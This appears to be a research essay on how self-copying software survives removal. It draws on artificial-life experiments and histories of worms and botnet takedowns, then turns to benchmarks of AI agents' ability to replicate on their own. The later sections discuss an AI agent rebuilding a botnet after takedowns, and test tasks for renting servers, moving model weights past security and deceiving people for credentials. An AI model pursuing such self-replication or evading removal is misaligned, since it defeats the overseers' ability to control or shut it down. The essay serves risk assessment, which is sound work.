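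Computer viruses differed most clearly from living things in that they did not evolve. New variants appeared, but programmers wrote them. Some viruses altered their own code from copy to copy, but this changed only their appearance and followed a pattern that a human had designed. Spafford concluded that viruses were not alive, and thought that one able to evolve would probably be larger than the operating system it ran on.

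Tierra suggests that size isn't the main obstacle to evolution in software. Ray argued that ordinary machine code evolves poorly because it is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks the program. To avoid this, he gave Tierra's language only 32 instructions and had programs find other pieces of code by searching nearby for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address. Ordinary computers also copy files almost perfectly, so a worm is in little danger of crossing the error threshold but gets hardly any of the variation that selection needs.

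The Z80 experiments are some evidence against the idea that real machine code is too brittle to evolve. However, the programs were tiny, and in the 2024 version, the simulator redirected any attempt to reach outside a pair's memory back inside it. A modern operating system would normally stop a program that tried to reach outside its memory. One reason Ray gave for using a simulated computer was that programs evolving on real machines might become hard to eradicate because their code kept changing.

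Software may not need to evolve to persist, though. Spafford observed that many viruses had "firmly rooted themselves" in the world's computers and disks, and expected them to trouble users for years, even though they had failed his test.

### Free resources and no defenders

These experiments show that replication and selection don't require reasoning, and that under favourable conditions replication doesn't require a designer. They are much weaker evidence about software on real networks.

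Simulators such as Tierra provide their organisms with processor time and memory. A worm also uses resources that others provide, but it has to get into each new machine, while a Tierra organism only has to request more memory. The simulated world also doesn't change the way real computers do when their owners install patches or buy new models.

A more serious problem is the way these worlds remove programs. Tierra's reaper stops killing when less than 80% of the memory is full, so it can never drive a small population to extinction. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* describes the standard Avida set-up, which always holds 3,600 organisms because each newborn replaces a random one. The average reproduction number is therefore about 1, whatever the programs are like. In the soups, too, a program disappears only when a mutation, its partner's code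 or its own code overwrites it.

A program can take over any of these worlds by copying itself slightly better than its rivals. On a real network, it could beat every rival and still die out if people removed copies faster than it made them. No one in these experiments tried to eliminate the population, so we can't learn from them how high a removal rate a simple replicator could survive.

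## How long worms and botnets have lasted

On the internet, unlike in Tierra or Avida, people have tried for decades to remove self-copying programs, and some of these programs have outlasted the effort. This history shows how simple replicators fare when people try to remove them, although it isn't a controlled comparison because each program faced different machines and defenders.

### Two fast worms with different endings

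Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. It could infect Sun-3 workstations and VAX minicomputers, both common at the time, if they ran a Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. The usual estimate, a rough guess, is that it infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. Copies piled up on the same machines and slowed them so badly that administrators noticed within hours. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and shared fixes. The outbreak was largely over within days, and nobody released an improved version.

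The Morris worm was fairly sophisticated for its time, with several ways of getting into a machine. But its host pool was small, and almost every machine in it had a skilled administrator who wanted the worm gone. The removal rate rose sharply at the same time as fixes shrank the pool.

Slammer was much simpler. It had one way in and could infect only computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software or a related product, MSDE 2000. The antivirus company F-Secure told ordinary users at the time that their machines weren't at risk. The worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A preliminary notice to network operators, NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*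 (2003), put the number of victims at 75,000 or more, "probably considerably more". At the initial rate, one copy would become 75,000 after about 16 doublings, in less than two and a half minutes.

Slammer existed only in a machine's working memory, so a restart erased it. But another copy could reinfect the machine if the owner hadn't installed the patch. Years later, Computerworld described the worm as still "drifting around on a few old systems".

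Leftover copies from the original outbreak can't easily explain Slammer's persistence. Suppose infected servers restart once a month on average. If 75,000 copies had stopped spreading, the expected number left would fall below one within a year. With an R of 0.9, it would be below one after ten years, although an R of 0.95 would leave about 190 copies. Slammer must therefore have replaced nearly all its losses, unless people kept releasing it.

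The worm was so fast that it needed very few vulnerable hosts to keep spreading. Its doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that each copy infected a new server about every 12 seconds, when at least 75,000 servers were vulnerable. If only ten vulnerable servers were left, a copy trying random addresses at the same speed would find one in about a day. If it ran for a month before a restart, its R would be almost 30. The real figure was surely much lower, because many network operators blocked the worm's traffic, but R could fall a long way and still be above 1.

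### Conficker after its makers lost control

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, about a third of all Windows machines still lacked the patch. The worm's makers released a second version with more ways of spreading on 29 December 2008, and further versions in early 2009. They also designed Conficker to switch off Windows updates and security software to hinder its removal.

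The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, took over most of the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. This cut most of the botnet off from its makers during 2009, and they later abandoned it. The infected machines kept contacting those addresses, and the coalition logged the connections on its own servers, a setup known as a sinkhole.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these logs to study what determines how fast people clean up infected machines. Conficker suited this because its makers had stopped responding to defenders, so changes in the number of infected machines mostly reflected what their owners did.

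The logs ran from February 2009 to September 2014, and the study covered 62 countries. For each country, the researchers divided the average number of distinct IP addresses that contacted the sinkhole each hour by the number of broadband subscribers. They removed the weekly figures that differed most from neighboring weeks, since most sudden drops came from sinkhole failures. They also excluded India and Malaysia, where the measurement problems were too severe.

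They then fitted a two-part curve to each country's figures. In the first part, the worm's growth slows as it runs out of machines to infect, and in the second, its numbers fall by a constant percentage each week. This simple curve accounted for at least 95% of the variation in every country. Standard epidemic models did worse in almost all of them. Their results were also hard to interpret, because different combinations of their settings sometimes fitted equally well.

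The worm's infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, with declines elsewhere ranging from about 23% to more than 50%. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Almost seven years after the worm appeared, DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still routinely requesting instructions.

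In most countries, Conficker kept growing for more than a year after its makers had lost control of most of it, so its R must have been above 1 without their help. No outside event seems to explain why the growth stopped. Microsoft had released its patches long before, and the police made arrests only in mid-2011, after the decline had begun. Asghari and colleagues think the worm ran out of vulnerable machines.

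In the simple population model, an infection that runs out of clean machines levels off and stays there. Conficker declined instead, probably because its host pool was shrinking. It could infect Windows XP and Vista but not Windows 7, so it lost a possible host each time somebody replaced an old PC.

The 37% decline is a net figure, so it doesn't show how much the worm was still spreading. In the population model, it corresponds to a net loss of about 0.47 per year. If no machines were still catching the worm, the removal rate was 0.47 per year and R was zero. The same decline would result if people removed copies twice as fast, at 0.94 per year, and R was 0.5. R was probably not zero, because two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers caught Conficker again soon after cleaning their machines.

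A population of one million infected machines that shrinks by 37% a year takes about 30 years to fall to one. In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Hadi Asghari said that the people whose machines were still infected "might remain infected forever".

Slammer and Conficker both lasted more than ten years, but for different reasons. A Conficker infection survived restarts and could last as long as the PC, so the worm could still be common years after its R, the average number of new infections each infection caused, had fallen well below 1. Its later years mostly reflect how long people keep old computers. Restarting a machine removed Slammer, so the worm could last only by continually reinfecting machines.

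### What national clean-up campaigns changed

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centres to help clean infected machines. The German centre identified infected customers, had their internet providers inform them, and offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Asghari and colleagues expected countries with such centres to get rid of Conficker faster.

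They found no sign that the campaigns helped. Infections didn't grow more slowly or decline faster in countries with campaigns, and the campaigns couldn't explain any lower peaks. In a statistical test of the rates of decline, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.54). With so few campaign countries, though, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010.

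The campaigns aimed at the right networks, since most infected machines belonged to customers of ordinary internet providers. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data to these providers. The providers may have done little with it, because contacting customers costs money and a botnet without operators seemed harmless. When providers did send warnings, some customers repeatedly ignored them. Still, the two North American providers that told the researchers about their warnings had comparatively few infections at the peak. Finland, which had run a notification system since 2005, had low infection rates for years.

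Conficker therefore seems to have survived later on more because people neglected to remove it than because nobody could. If it had started destroying files, internet providers would presumably have disconnected more customers, and customers would have taken more notice.

Neglecting Conficker was probably a mistake, because machines infected with it were likely to have other infections too. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's sinkhole logs with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. Over six weeks, 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in Conficker's logs. The overlap was 6% when they compared the logs day by day, which reduces errors from reassigned addresses.

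### Mirai and Kimwolf

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected cheap devices such as home routers, cameras and air-quality monitors. Its operators used it for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that it stops working. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. The number of infections peaked at 600,000 at the end of November 2016 and had fallen to about 100,000 three months later.

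These figures come from the main study of the botnet, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues. It concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. The French hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than one terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, which called them the largest on public record.

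Devices infected with Mirai searched for new victims automatically, but the operators' servers installed the program on them. Mirai therefore did not spread fully autonomously, and the servers were a point of control. Restarting a device erased Mirai, as it did Slammer, so even keeping the number of infected devices steady required constant reinfection. After the peak, that number halved about every five weeks, whereas Conficker's took around 18 months to halve.

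The code has lasted much longer than that first population. Mirai's author published it in the autumn of 2016, and other programmers have been modifying it ever since. In August 2026, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described another botnet built on it. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) classified 46.5% of the network-level attack traffic it blocked in the third quarter of 2026 as Mirai traffic. Mirai is therefore still widespread as a family of programs, but people made the changes to it. Its age is evidence that programmers still find the code useful, but it is little evidence of how long a Mirai botnet would last without them.

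Kimwolf depended even more on people. It split off from an older botnet called Aisuru in August 2025 and had infected more than two million devices by January 2026, according to measurements by the security company Synthient (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). About two-thirds were unofficial Android television boxes with no built-in security. The operators had found a way to reach devices on home networks that are normally hidden from the internet, which a researcher quoted by CyberScoop called "an untapped population of bots". Kimwolf didn't need to be especially sophisticated once its operators could reach so many devices.

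After one attempt to disable Kimwolf's control servers, its operators rebuilt the botnet from almost nothing to two million devices within a couple of days. In February 2026, researchers at Unit 42 found a new version that no longer contained any code for spreading, apparently because the operators now used separate tools to install it. The program was about 1.7 million bytes long, some 4,600 times as large as Slammer, but without its operators its R was zero, so it could have remained on infected devices but not spread to new ones.

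In March 2026, police in several countries disrupted Kimwolf and three other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May.

The evidence of what has happened to Kimwolf since then is indirect. Cloudflare blocked 251 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, and suggested that the police action might be the reason. But such attacks had increased more than sixfold in the second quarter, just after the police action, according to Cloudflare's report on the first half of 2026. Attack counts also don't measure how many devices still carry Kimwolf, since an infected device may receive no orders.

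### Neglected machines or clever code

Conficker is the best test of whether neglected machines or clever code explain long survival, because every country faced much the same worm. Peak infections ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to more than 1% in others, a hundredfold difference that the worm's code can't explain.

Infection rates differed between countries partly because some had more computers running Windows XP or Vista. After adjusting for this, Asghari and colleagues found that a country's general level of computing development and its rate of software piracy accounted for 78% of the remaining variation. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy rates had 5.5 times as many infections per XP or Vista user as countries with low rates, and countries with low computing development had 2.2 times as many as those with high development. One likely reason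 for the link with piracy is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates, fearing an update would disable their copy.

Piracy could also be a proxy for something else, such as a shortage of money for new computers or technical support, but that too would be a characteristic of the machines and their owners.

The evidence on Conficker's decline is weaker. Infections tended to fall faster in countries where people abandoned Windows XP and Vista more quickly, but the correlation was only 0.26. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of these systems. Asghari and colleagues infer that people with infected machines were less likely than others to upgrade, which is plausible, but continued reinfection could produce the same pattern.

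It is also hard to tell how much of Conficker's persistence came from neglect and how much from clever code. A PC that hadn't received an update for three years might have had a careless owner, or Conficker might have switched the updates off. The worm's second version also spread faster. Comparing countries can't show how much these features mattered, because the worm had them in every country.

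The Slammer worm lasted more than ten years, although it had no defences against removal and nobody updated it. The Morris worm had more ways of getting into machines but lasted only days, because its hosts had attentive administrators. Conficker still had a million machines after six years, while Slammer had only a few old systems, and Conficker's cleverer code probably helps to explain the difference. Clever code wasn't necessary for survival, but Slammer and Conficker both needed machines that nobody was looking after.

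Many television boxes come with malware already installed, so a program can stay common without copying itself, as long as people keep buying the boxes. A botnet called Popa had been using millions of them for four years when KrebsOnSecurity wrote about it in June 2026. In November, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Google and its partners had dismantled another botnet, which had 1.3 million boxes. Kimwolf and the three botnets that police targeted with it had also competed for the same vulnerable devices. Any one of these programs could disappear without making the devices safer, so the supply of vulnerable devices can easily outlast the software that runs on them.

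### Counts of addresses and missing failures

Most of the population figures above come from counts of internet addresses, which can differ greatly from the number of machines. In Germany, a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months. An infected German PC could therefore appear in a week's log under seven addresses. The Conficker sinkhole recorded 223 million different addresses in 2009, far more than the number of infected machines. Address counts can also be too low, because several machines in one home or office often share an address.

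Kimwolf's numbers have the same problem. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week from a botnet of about two million devices. The Chinese security company XLab recorded more than 3.66 million addresses in total but at most 1.83 million in one day, according to Security Affairs' *Massive Android botnet Kimwolf infects millions, strikes with DDoS*. After further disruption, the daily figure fell to about 200,000. Even a daily count misses devices that are switched off, so none of these numbers is exact.

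Trends are more reliable than totals if the counting method stays the same. This is why Asghari and colleagues used hourly averages, which miss many machines but rarely count one twice. Their estimate of the decline also fits the rough totals. The Conficker Working Group estimated that more than five million computers were infected around the time of the peak. If that number fell from five million by 37% a year, about 900,000 would remain by September 2014, close to the study's figure of nearly a million.

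A harder problem is survivorship bias, which comes from examining only the cases that lasted. People still write about Slammer and Conficker because they spread widely and lasted. A worm that infected 40 machines and died out over a weekend probably left no record. The 814 viruses that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined are a less selective sample, and many disappeared within two months, but even these had been successful enough for a magazine to track them.

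Because of this survivorship bias, we can't use the record to estimate how likely a simple worm is to last. Of 1,000 programs like Slammer, one might survive for a decade, or 300 might. We also can't estimate how much a given skill improves the odds without knowing how many failed worms had it. But a single survivor that lacks an ability proves that survival is possible without it. Slammer's long life is therefore good evidence that software can persist without adapting, however many similar worms failed.

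Studies may also miss some long-lived worms and botnets. Kimwolf drew attention when its infected devices looked up one of its web addresses so often that it topped Cloudflare's worldwide rankings. A small botnet that attacked nobody could last for years without being noticed.

People updated Conficker, Mirai and Kimwolf, so how long these programs lasted depended partly on their operators' persistence. The clearest evidence of how long software lasts without such help comes from Slammer and from Conficker after 2009. These are only two cases, and both infected conventional computers in the 2000s, when patches often took longer to reach machines than they do now.

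The table compares the five programs. None of them had to pay for computing, because the owners of the infected machines supplied it.

| Program | Copied itself | Self-sustaining without operators | Acted against removal | Adapted without human help | Could plan or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Yes | Briefly | Slightly | No, and nobody updated it | No |
| Slammer (2003) | Yes | Probably, for years | No | No, and nobody updated it | No |
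| Conficker (2008) | Yes | Yes, until about the end of 2010 | Yes, as its makers had designed it to | No, its makers updated it until 2009 | No |
| Mirai (2016) | Partly, with the help of its operators' servers | No | Slightly | No, many programmers have modified it | No |
| Kimwolf (2025) | Not in the version found in February 2026 | No | Yes, through backup control channels | No, its operators updated it | No |

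## What takedowns removed and what came back

Many machines stayed infected with Conficker because nobody made much effort to clean them. Takedowns show what happens when people try harder. They resemble natural experiments, because defenders disrupt a botnet on a known date and can then count what is left. But they are rough ones, because defenders choose which botnets to attack and often change several things at once.

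A botnet can outlast a takedown because the infected machines stay infected, or because people infect new ones. News reports tend to use the same name for the old and new sets of machines, which makes some botnets look more durable than they were.

### Botnets without central servers

Police can disable a simple botnet by seizing the central servers that send its orders. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another, so seizing a few servers achieves little. In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared twelve variants of these botnets and tested prototype attacks on those still active in late 2012.

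Researchers found that many peer-to-peer botnets were far more resilient than centralised ones, but that every one they studied was open to at least one kind of attack. Zeus, which stole banking passwords, and Sality, which installed other malware, strongly resisted attempts to redirect their machines to a defender's server. Kelihos, which mainly sent spam, and ZeroAccess, another malware installer, were easier to redirect.

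The botnets lasted from eight months to at least five years, and their resilience only partly explained how long they survived. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived, although in principle it would have been fairly easy to take over. A weakness shortens a botnet's life only if somebody has the time and money to exploit it, and Rossow and colleagues point out that attacking a network of millions of machines can tie up significant resources for a long time.

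Defenders may not know how big a botnet is. One program queried machines infected with a version of Sality about their neighbours and found about 22,000 addresses in a day. Another joined the same network, waited for other machines to contact it, and found about 912,000.

### GameOver Zeus

Researchers estimated that the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, better known as GameOver Zeus, had infected 500,000 to one million computers, according to the law firm Hunton's *DOJ Announces Multinational Efforts to Disrupt Gameover Zeus Botnet* (2014).

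The takeover of the Gameover Zeus botnet began on 30 May 2014, according to Shadowserver Foundation's *Gameover Zeus & Cryptolocker* (2014). Police in several countries and their private partners redirected infected machines to a substitute server that a US court had authorised. According to the US Department of Justice (2014), the operators fought back in real time, but by the end of the weekend the defenders had cut off more than 300,000 machines from them.

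Six weeks later, all or nearly all of the active machines were communicating only with the substitute server, so the operators had lost control of almost the whole botnet. But the number of infected machines had fallen by just 31%, according to the Department of Justice (2014). At that rate, it would halve about every 11 weeks.

Rossow and colleagues had rated this botnet as one of the hardest to disrupt. They expected attacks to disrupt it only temporarily unless defenders also dealt with its backup channels, which would take a coordinated effort by many organisations. Defenders made such an effort in 2014, and the takedown was still effective in July.

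US prosecutors charged Bogachev, whom the Department of Justice (2014) called an administrator of the botnet, but didn't have him in custody. New malware was already circulating by July, according to *Feds Declare Big Win Over Cryptolocker Ransomware*. It doesn't seem to have come close to the size of the original.

### Kelihos

Kelihos was easier to disrupt than GameOver Zeus, but it came back repeatedly. In September 2011, Kaspersky and Microsoft redirected its machines to a server that Kaspersky controlled, which logged 49,007 addresses in the first few days. Microsoft later estimated that the botnet had shrunk to fewer than 10,000 infected computers, less than a quarter of its former size.

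By then the operators were working on a second version. It surfaced within three weeks of the takedown, according to a news report on Vulners, or after some months, according to the Honeynet Project's *FAQ on Kelihos.B/Hlux.B sinkholing* (2012). The second botnet had 118,000 machines when defenders redirected it in March 2012, roughly twice as many as the first.

The Honeynet Project, which took part in the second operation, expected the operators to rebuild again. Sophos (2012) reported that, within about a week, the operators had abandoned the second botnet, paid other criminals to infect new machines and set up a third, nearly identical botnet. According to the report on Vulners, the third botnet was running within 20 minutes.

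Meanwhile, the second botnet slowly shrank as owners cleaned or reinstalled their machines. After 19 months, only about 1,000 machines a month were still contacting the defenders' server, according to Kaspersky's *Sinkholing the Hlux/Kelihos Botnet* (2013). That fall from 118,000 means the number halved about every 12 weeks, a rate similar to GameOver Zeus's. The similarity may be partly coincidence, since the GameOver Zeus figure covers only six weeks and the two Kelihos counts cover different lengths of time.

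アドリアンヘンドリック (2013) objected to Kaspersky's figure in a post to a security mailing list, *Securelist.com (Kaspersky) released a misleading information about Kelihos Botnet actual status*, and listed about 100,000 current infections in nine countries. Both counts could well be right, because Kaspersky was counting the machines cut off in 2012, while the higher figure probably described the botnet the operators were using in 2013.

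Defenders took down Kelihos again in 2013, in front of an audience at a security conference. According to MalwareTech's *Significant Increase in Kelihos Botnet Activity* (2016), the operator then kept the botnet at a fraction of its former size, sometimes leaving it idle for weeks or months, until activity rose sharply in mid-2016. Its size in those years therefore depended more on what the operator wanted than on what the software could do.

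The April 2017 operation against Kelihos went further. According to Shadowserver Foundation's *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017), police took over the entire peer-to-peer network, disrupted the servers behind it and blocked its backup web addresses, and Spanish officers arrested the suspected operator in Barcelona. No new Kelihos botnet seems to have followed, although there are no good counts from later years.

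### Emotet

In the GameOver Zeus and Kelihos takedowns, defenders mostly left the malware on the infected machines. The police who took down Emotet removed it, so the Emotet case shows whether a botnet can return after losing nearly all its machines.

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and later became a service that installed malware for other criminals. Its operators ran it through several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, police in several countries took control of these servers from the inside, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

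The police then used Emotet's update process to send infected machines a file that cut them off from the operators. About 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected since the previous April, according to the Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. On 25 April 2021, German police used the same infrastructure to uninstall Emotet. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) says this effectively wiped out the botnet.

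Emotet returned in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines TrickBot had already infected. Researchers quoted in Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* (2022) attributed much of the comeback to the ransomware gang Conti, which had relied on Emotet to get into victims' networks and wanted it back. Police had arrested two people during the January operation, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021), but evidently enough of the group was still at large to rebuild the botnet.

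The new control servers appeared in November, but the number of infected machines did not begin to rise substantially until mid-January. By early March, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries since the botnet's return, and judged that it was still smaller than before (*Emotet Redux*, 2022).

This recovery depended on people who still had the Emotet program, knew how to run it and had business partners willing to help, and hardly at all on any machine staying infected.

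### Mozi

Mozi, which appeared in 2019, infected home routers, cameras and similar devices. It spread automatically, and each infected device could supply the program to the next, so Mozi didn't need a central server to make new copies.

Mozi's activity collapsed in August 2023, first in India and a week later in China. ESET's *Who killed Mozi?* (2023) traced the collapse to a command that installed a program to shut Mozi down and take its place. Whoever sent the command had the private key that Mozi's creators used to sign commands. ESET therefore suspected either the creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. The Record's *Kill switch* reports that China had arrested the creators in 2021, which makes the second explanation plausible.

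Mozi survived this, although many people thought it was finished. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies found daily averages of about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. Almost all of the devices counted in 2025 still showed signs of searching for new victims.

Nobody seems to be maintaining the botnet. During ten months of observation, Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions of the program and no new commands, and the newest security flaw it exploited dated from 2022.

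Half of the individual copies disappeared within about 10 hours, and the average copy lasted about two days. These figures are probably too low, since the researchers' sensors could miss the beginning and end of an infection. Copies lasted about nine days on average on devices that the researchers saw supplying the program more than once.

Even if a typical copy lasts nine days, Mozi must have replaced its losses many times over. With an R of 0.9, the population would have shrunk by about 1.1% a day, leaving less than 4% of it after ten months. But the daily counts stayed roughly level, so R must have been close to 1. These counts are better evidence than Slammer's long life that software can sustain itself without operators or adaptation, because researchers measured the population directly.

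The supply of vulnerable devices also does not seem to be shrinking. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of addresses spreading Mozi rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025. Mohammed and colleagues suspect somebody connected a batch of old devices.

Mozi may have shrunk drastically in 2023 and grown back, or the command may have missed many devices. Regrowth would fit the population model, in which a one-off clean-up has little lasting effect if R is above 1 when the software is rare.

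### Software design or free operators

Some botnets recover, possibly because their software is hard to disrupt or because their operators are still free. The table compares the main cases.

| Takedown | What defenders cut | Machines already infected | What people did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | The operators' access to the machines | Down 31% in six weeks | Released new malware, apparently on a much smaller scale |
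| Kelihos, 2011 | The operators' access to the machines | Below a quarter of the original number within months | Built a larger botnet |
| Kelihos, 2012 | The operators' access to the machines | From 118,000 to about 1,000 in 19 months | Built another botnet within about a week |
| Kelihos, 2017 | The network, its servers and the suspected operator | No good later counts | Apparently nothing |
| Emotet, 2021 | The control servers, then the malware itself | Nearly all cleaned | Rebuilt it after about ten months |
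| Mozi, 2023 | The malware itself, through a signed command | Sharp fall in activity, but about 12,500 devices a day in 2025 | Apparently nothing |

GameOver Zeus was much harder to disrupt than Kelihos, but Kelihos recovered better. Emotet also returned, although it depended on servers that the police could take over. These cases suggest that design was not the main reason for recovery.

Whether the operators stayed free better matches what happened in these cases. Kelihos came back after each takedown that left its operators free, and apparently stopped after the arrest. But the 2017 operation also took over the entire network, so the arrest may not be the only reason it stopped.

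Kimwolf, the botnet of television boxes, may fit the same pattern. Its operators rebuilt it within days while they were free. Police have since arrested its alleged operator, and it is too early to say whether the botnet will return.

Operators who remain free don't always recover from a takedown, as GameOver Zeus shows. They also need a reason to continue and a source of new victims. Kelihos's operators could buy infections from other criminals, and Emotet's could get them from TrickBot. Rebuilding is easier when a takedown leaves such suppliers in business.

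The first explanation applies to an existing population of infected devices and the second to a new one, so neither covers every case. Mozi's creators had been under arrest for two years when someone sent the shut-off command, and the botnet is still running two years after that. It survived because its program is designed to find new devices by itself. Applying the two explanations to separate cases is a reasonable reading of the record, but there are too few botnets to confirm it.

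### When there is no operator

When a population has no operator, nobody replaces lost servers, buys new infections or updates the code. Whether it lasts then depends mostly on whether the software can find enough new hosts by itself. The GameOver Zeus and Kelihos populations couldn't replace their losses after they were cut off. If a population halves every 12 weeks, about 5% of it remains after a year. Conficker replaced its losses until vulnerable computers became scarce, and Mozi still does.

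Having no operator also helps software survive takedowns, because defenders have nobody to arrest, sue or pressure, and nobody can order the software to shut down. The command that shut down much of Mozi worked because somebody held the key needed to issue it.

Mohammed and colleagues identified 710 well-connected devices in the Mozi network, about 0.2% of the total, which nearly all the others had listed as contacts at some time. They suggest that removing these devices could seriously disrupt the network. This would probably interfere more with sending commands than with the program's spread, since every infected device carries a copy.

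Botnets would be harder to remove if an AI agent could do the operators' repair work itself. After the 2012 takedown, the people behind Kelihos noticed their loss, paid for new infections and launched a slightly altered version. These decisions took ordinary business judgment more than technical skill, but none of the programs described here could have made them unaided. An agent capable of making them would combine Mozi's independence with Kelihos's ability to start again, although it would still have a control point if it relied on one company's model.

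### Why defenders leave machines infected

In 2011, Kaspersky could have sent an update to remove the Kelihos malware from infected machines without their owners' consent, but it said this "would be illegal in most countries". Instead, Microsoft added Kelihos to its free removal tool and said it planned to work with internet providers and emergency response teams on the clean-up.

Rossow and colleagues explain that researchers considered remote cleaning unethical because a mistake could damage the infected machines. A defender usually can't tell whether an infected computer belongs to a teenager or runs equipment in a hospital. Redirecting machines to a defender's server is less intrusive and produces a record of infected addresses that providers can use to warn customers. Even so, Rossow and colleagues thought remote cleaning might become necessary if other methods stopped working.

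Police can get permission to do things that companies can't, but within limits. In 2017, a US warrant allowed officers to redirect Kelihos machines and record their addresses, which they could then pass to internet providers and others who could help remove the malware, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet*. The file that police sent to Emotet's victims in January 2021 did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

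Authorities don't always stop there, as they showed when they later uninstalled Emotet. In 2023, they also made infected machines download a program that removed the Qakbot botnet's malware, as the Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes. Both operations used channels that the botnets' operators had built. Defenders might have no such channel if the software takes no orders, and would then have to reach infected machines through their owners or internet providers.

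Infected machines remain a risk even when the operators have lost control of them. Kaspersky warned that it couldn't keep redirecting Kelihos forever and that only cleaning the machines would solve the problem. Other botnets can also use machines that are left infected, as the new Emotet did when it started on machines infected with TrickBot.

How much this restraint adds to persistence depends on whether the software still spreads. The second Kelihos botnet shrank by about 22% a month, a removal rate of roughly 0.25 per month if it gained no new machines. If a different program faced the same removal rate but each copy made 0.2 new copies a month, its R would be 0.8 and its population would take about 14 months to halve, instead of about three without new copies. If each copy made 0.3 new copies a month, R would be 1.2 and the population would grow until it ran short of hosts. Defenders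 could then bring R down to about 0.86 by raising the removal rate to 0.35 per month, but they would have to keep it there, which is harder than getting permission for a single clean-up.

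## What replication benchmarks for AI agents measure

Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether AI agents could do for themselves the kind of repair work that Kelihos's operators did. Most use component tests, each of which covers one step of replication, such as renting a computer or installing a model on it. Some, including Pan and colleagues, have run the whole process instead. Component tests are safer because the agent never has everything it needs to spread. They also show which steps the agent fails at, but not whether it could put the steps together.

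### The 2023 tasks

ARC Evals, now METR, produced one of the first suites. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, it built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. Harder ones included setting up an open-weight model on a rented server and emailing a student to trick them into revealing a university password. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails and played the student's role.

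The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. The best agent finished four tasks: the password search, a phone call and two web look-ups. On the task of setting up an open-weight model, no agent got further than renting a server and downloading some relevant code. Many runs ended with the agent repeating a failed command or making up an answer.

The researchers deliberately chose tasks that were easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They were fairly confident that any agent capable of ARA could do most or all of the tasks, so failure was good evidence that an agent couldn't replicate by itself. Success would have shown much less, partly because the researchers supplied the necessary accounts for most tasks. They left out stealing a model's weights because someone might already have leaked the weights.

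"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" concluded that the four agents it tested were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but that its tests couldn't rule out ARA in the next generation of models. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate.

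### RepliBench

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a much larger suite of 86 tasks in 20 families. Some web pages list 201 families, apparently because a footnote mark ran into the 20.

To choose the tasks, the researchers started with a model that replicates across the internet and worked backwards to the abilities it would need. They adapted this approach from fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. They identified four domains of ability and divided each one until its parts were small enough to test.

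| Domain | Types of task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Opening an account with a cloud provider, handling cryptocurrency, persuading simulated people to give money, passing an identity check | Strong with cloud providers and cryptocurrency, some success at persuasion, complete failure on the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Moving a model's files to another server despite security measures | Success against simple security, difficulty with more realistic defences |
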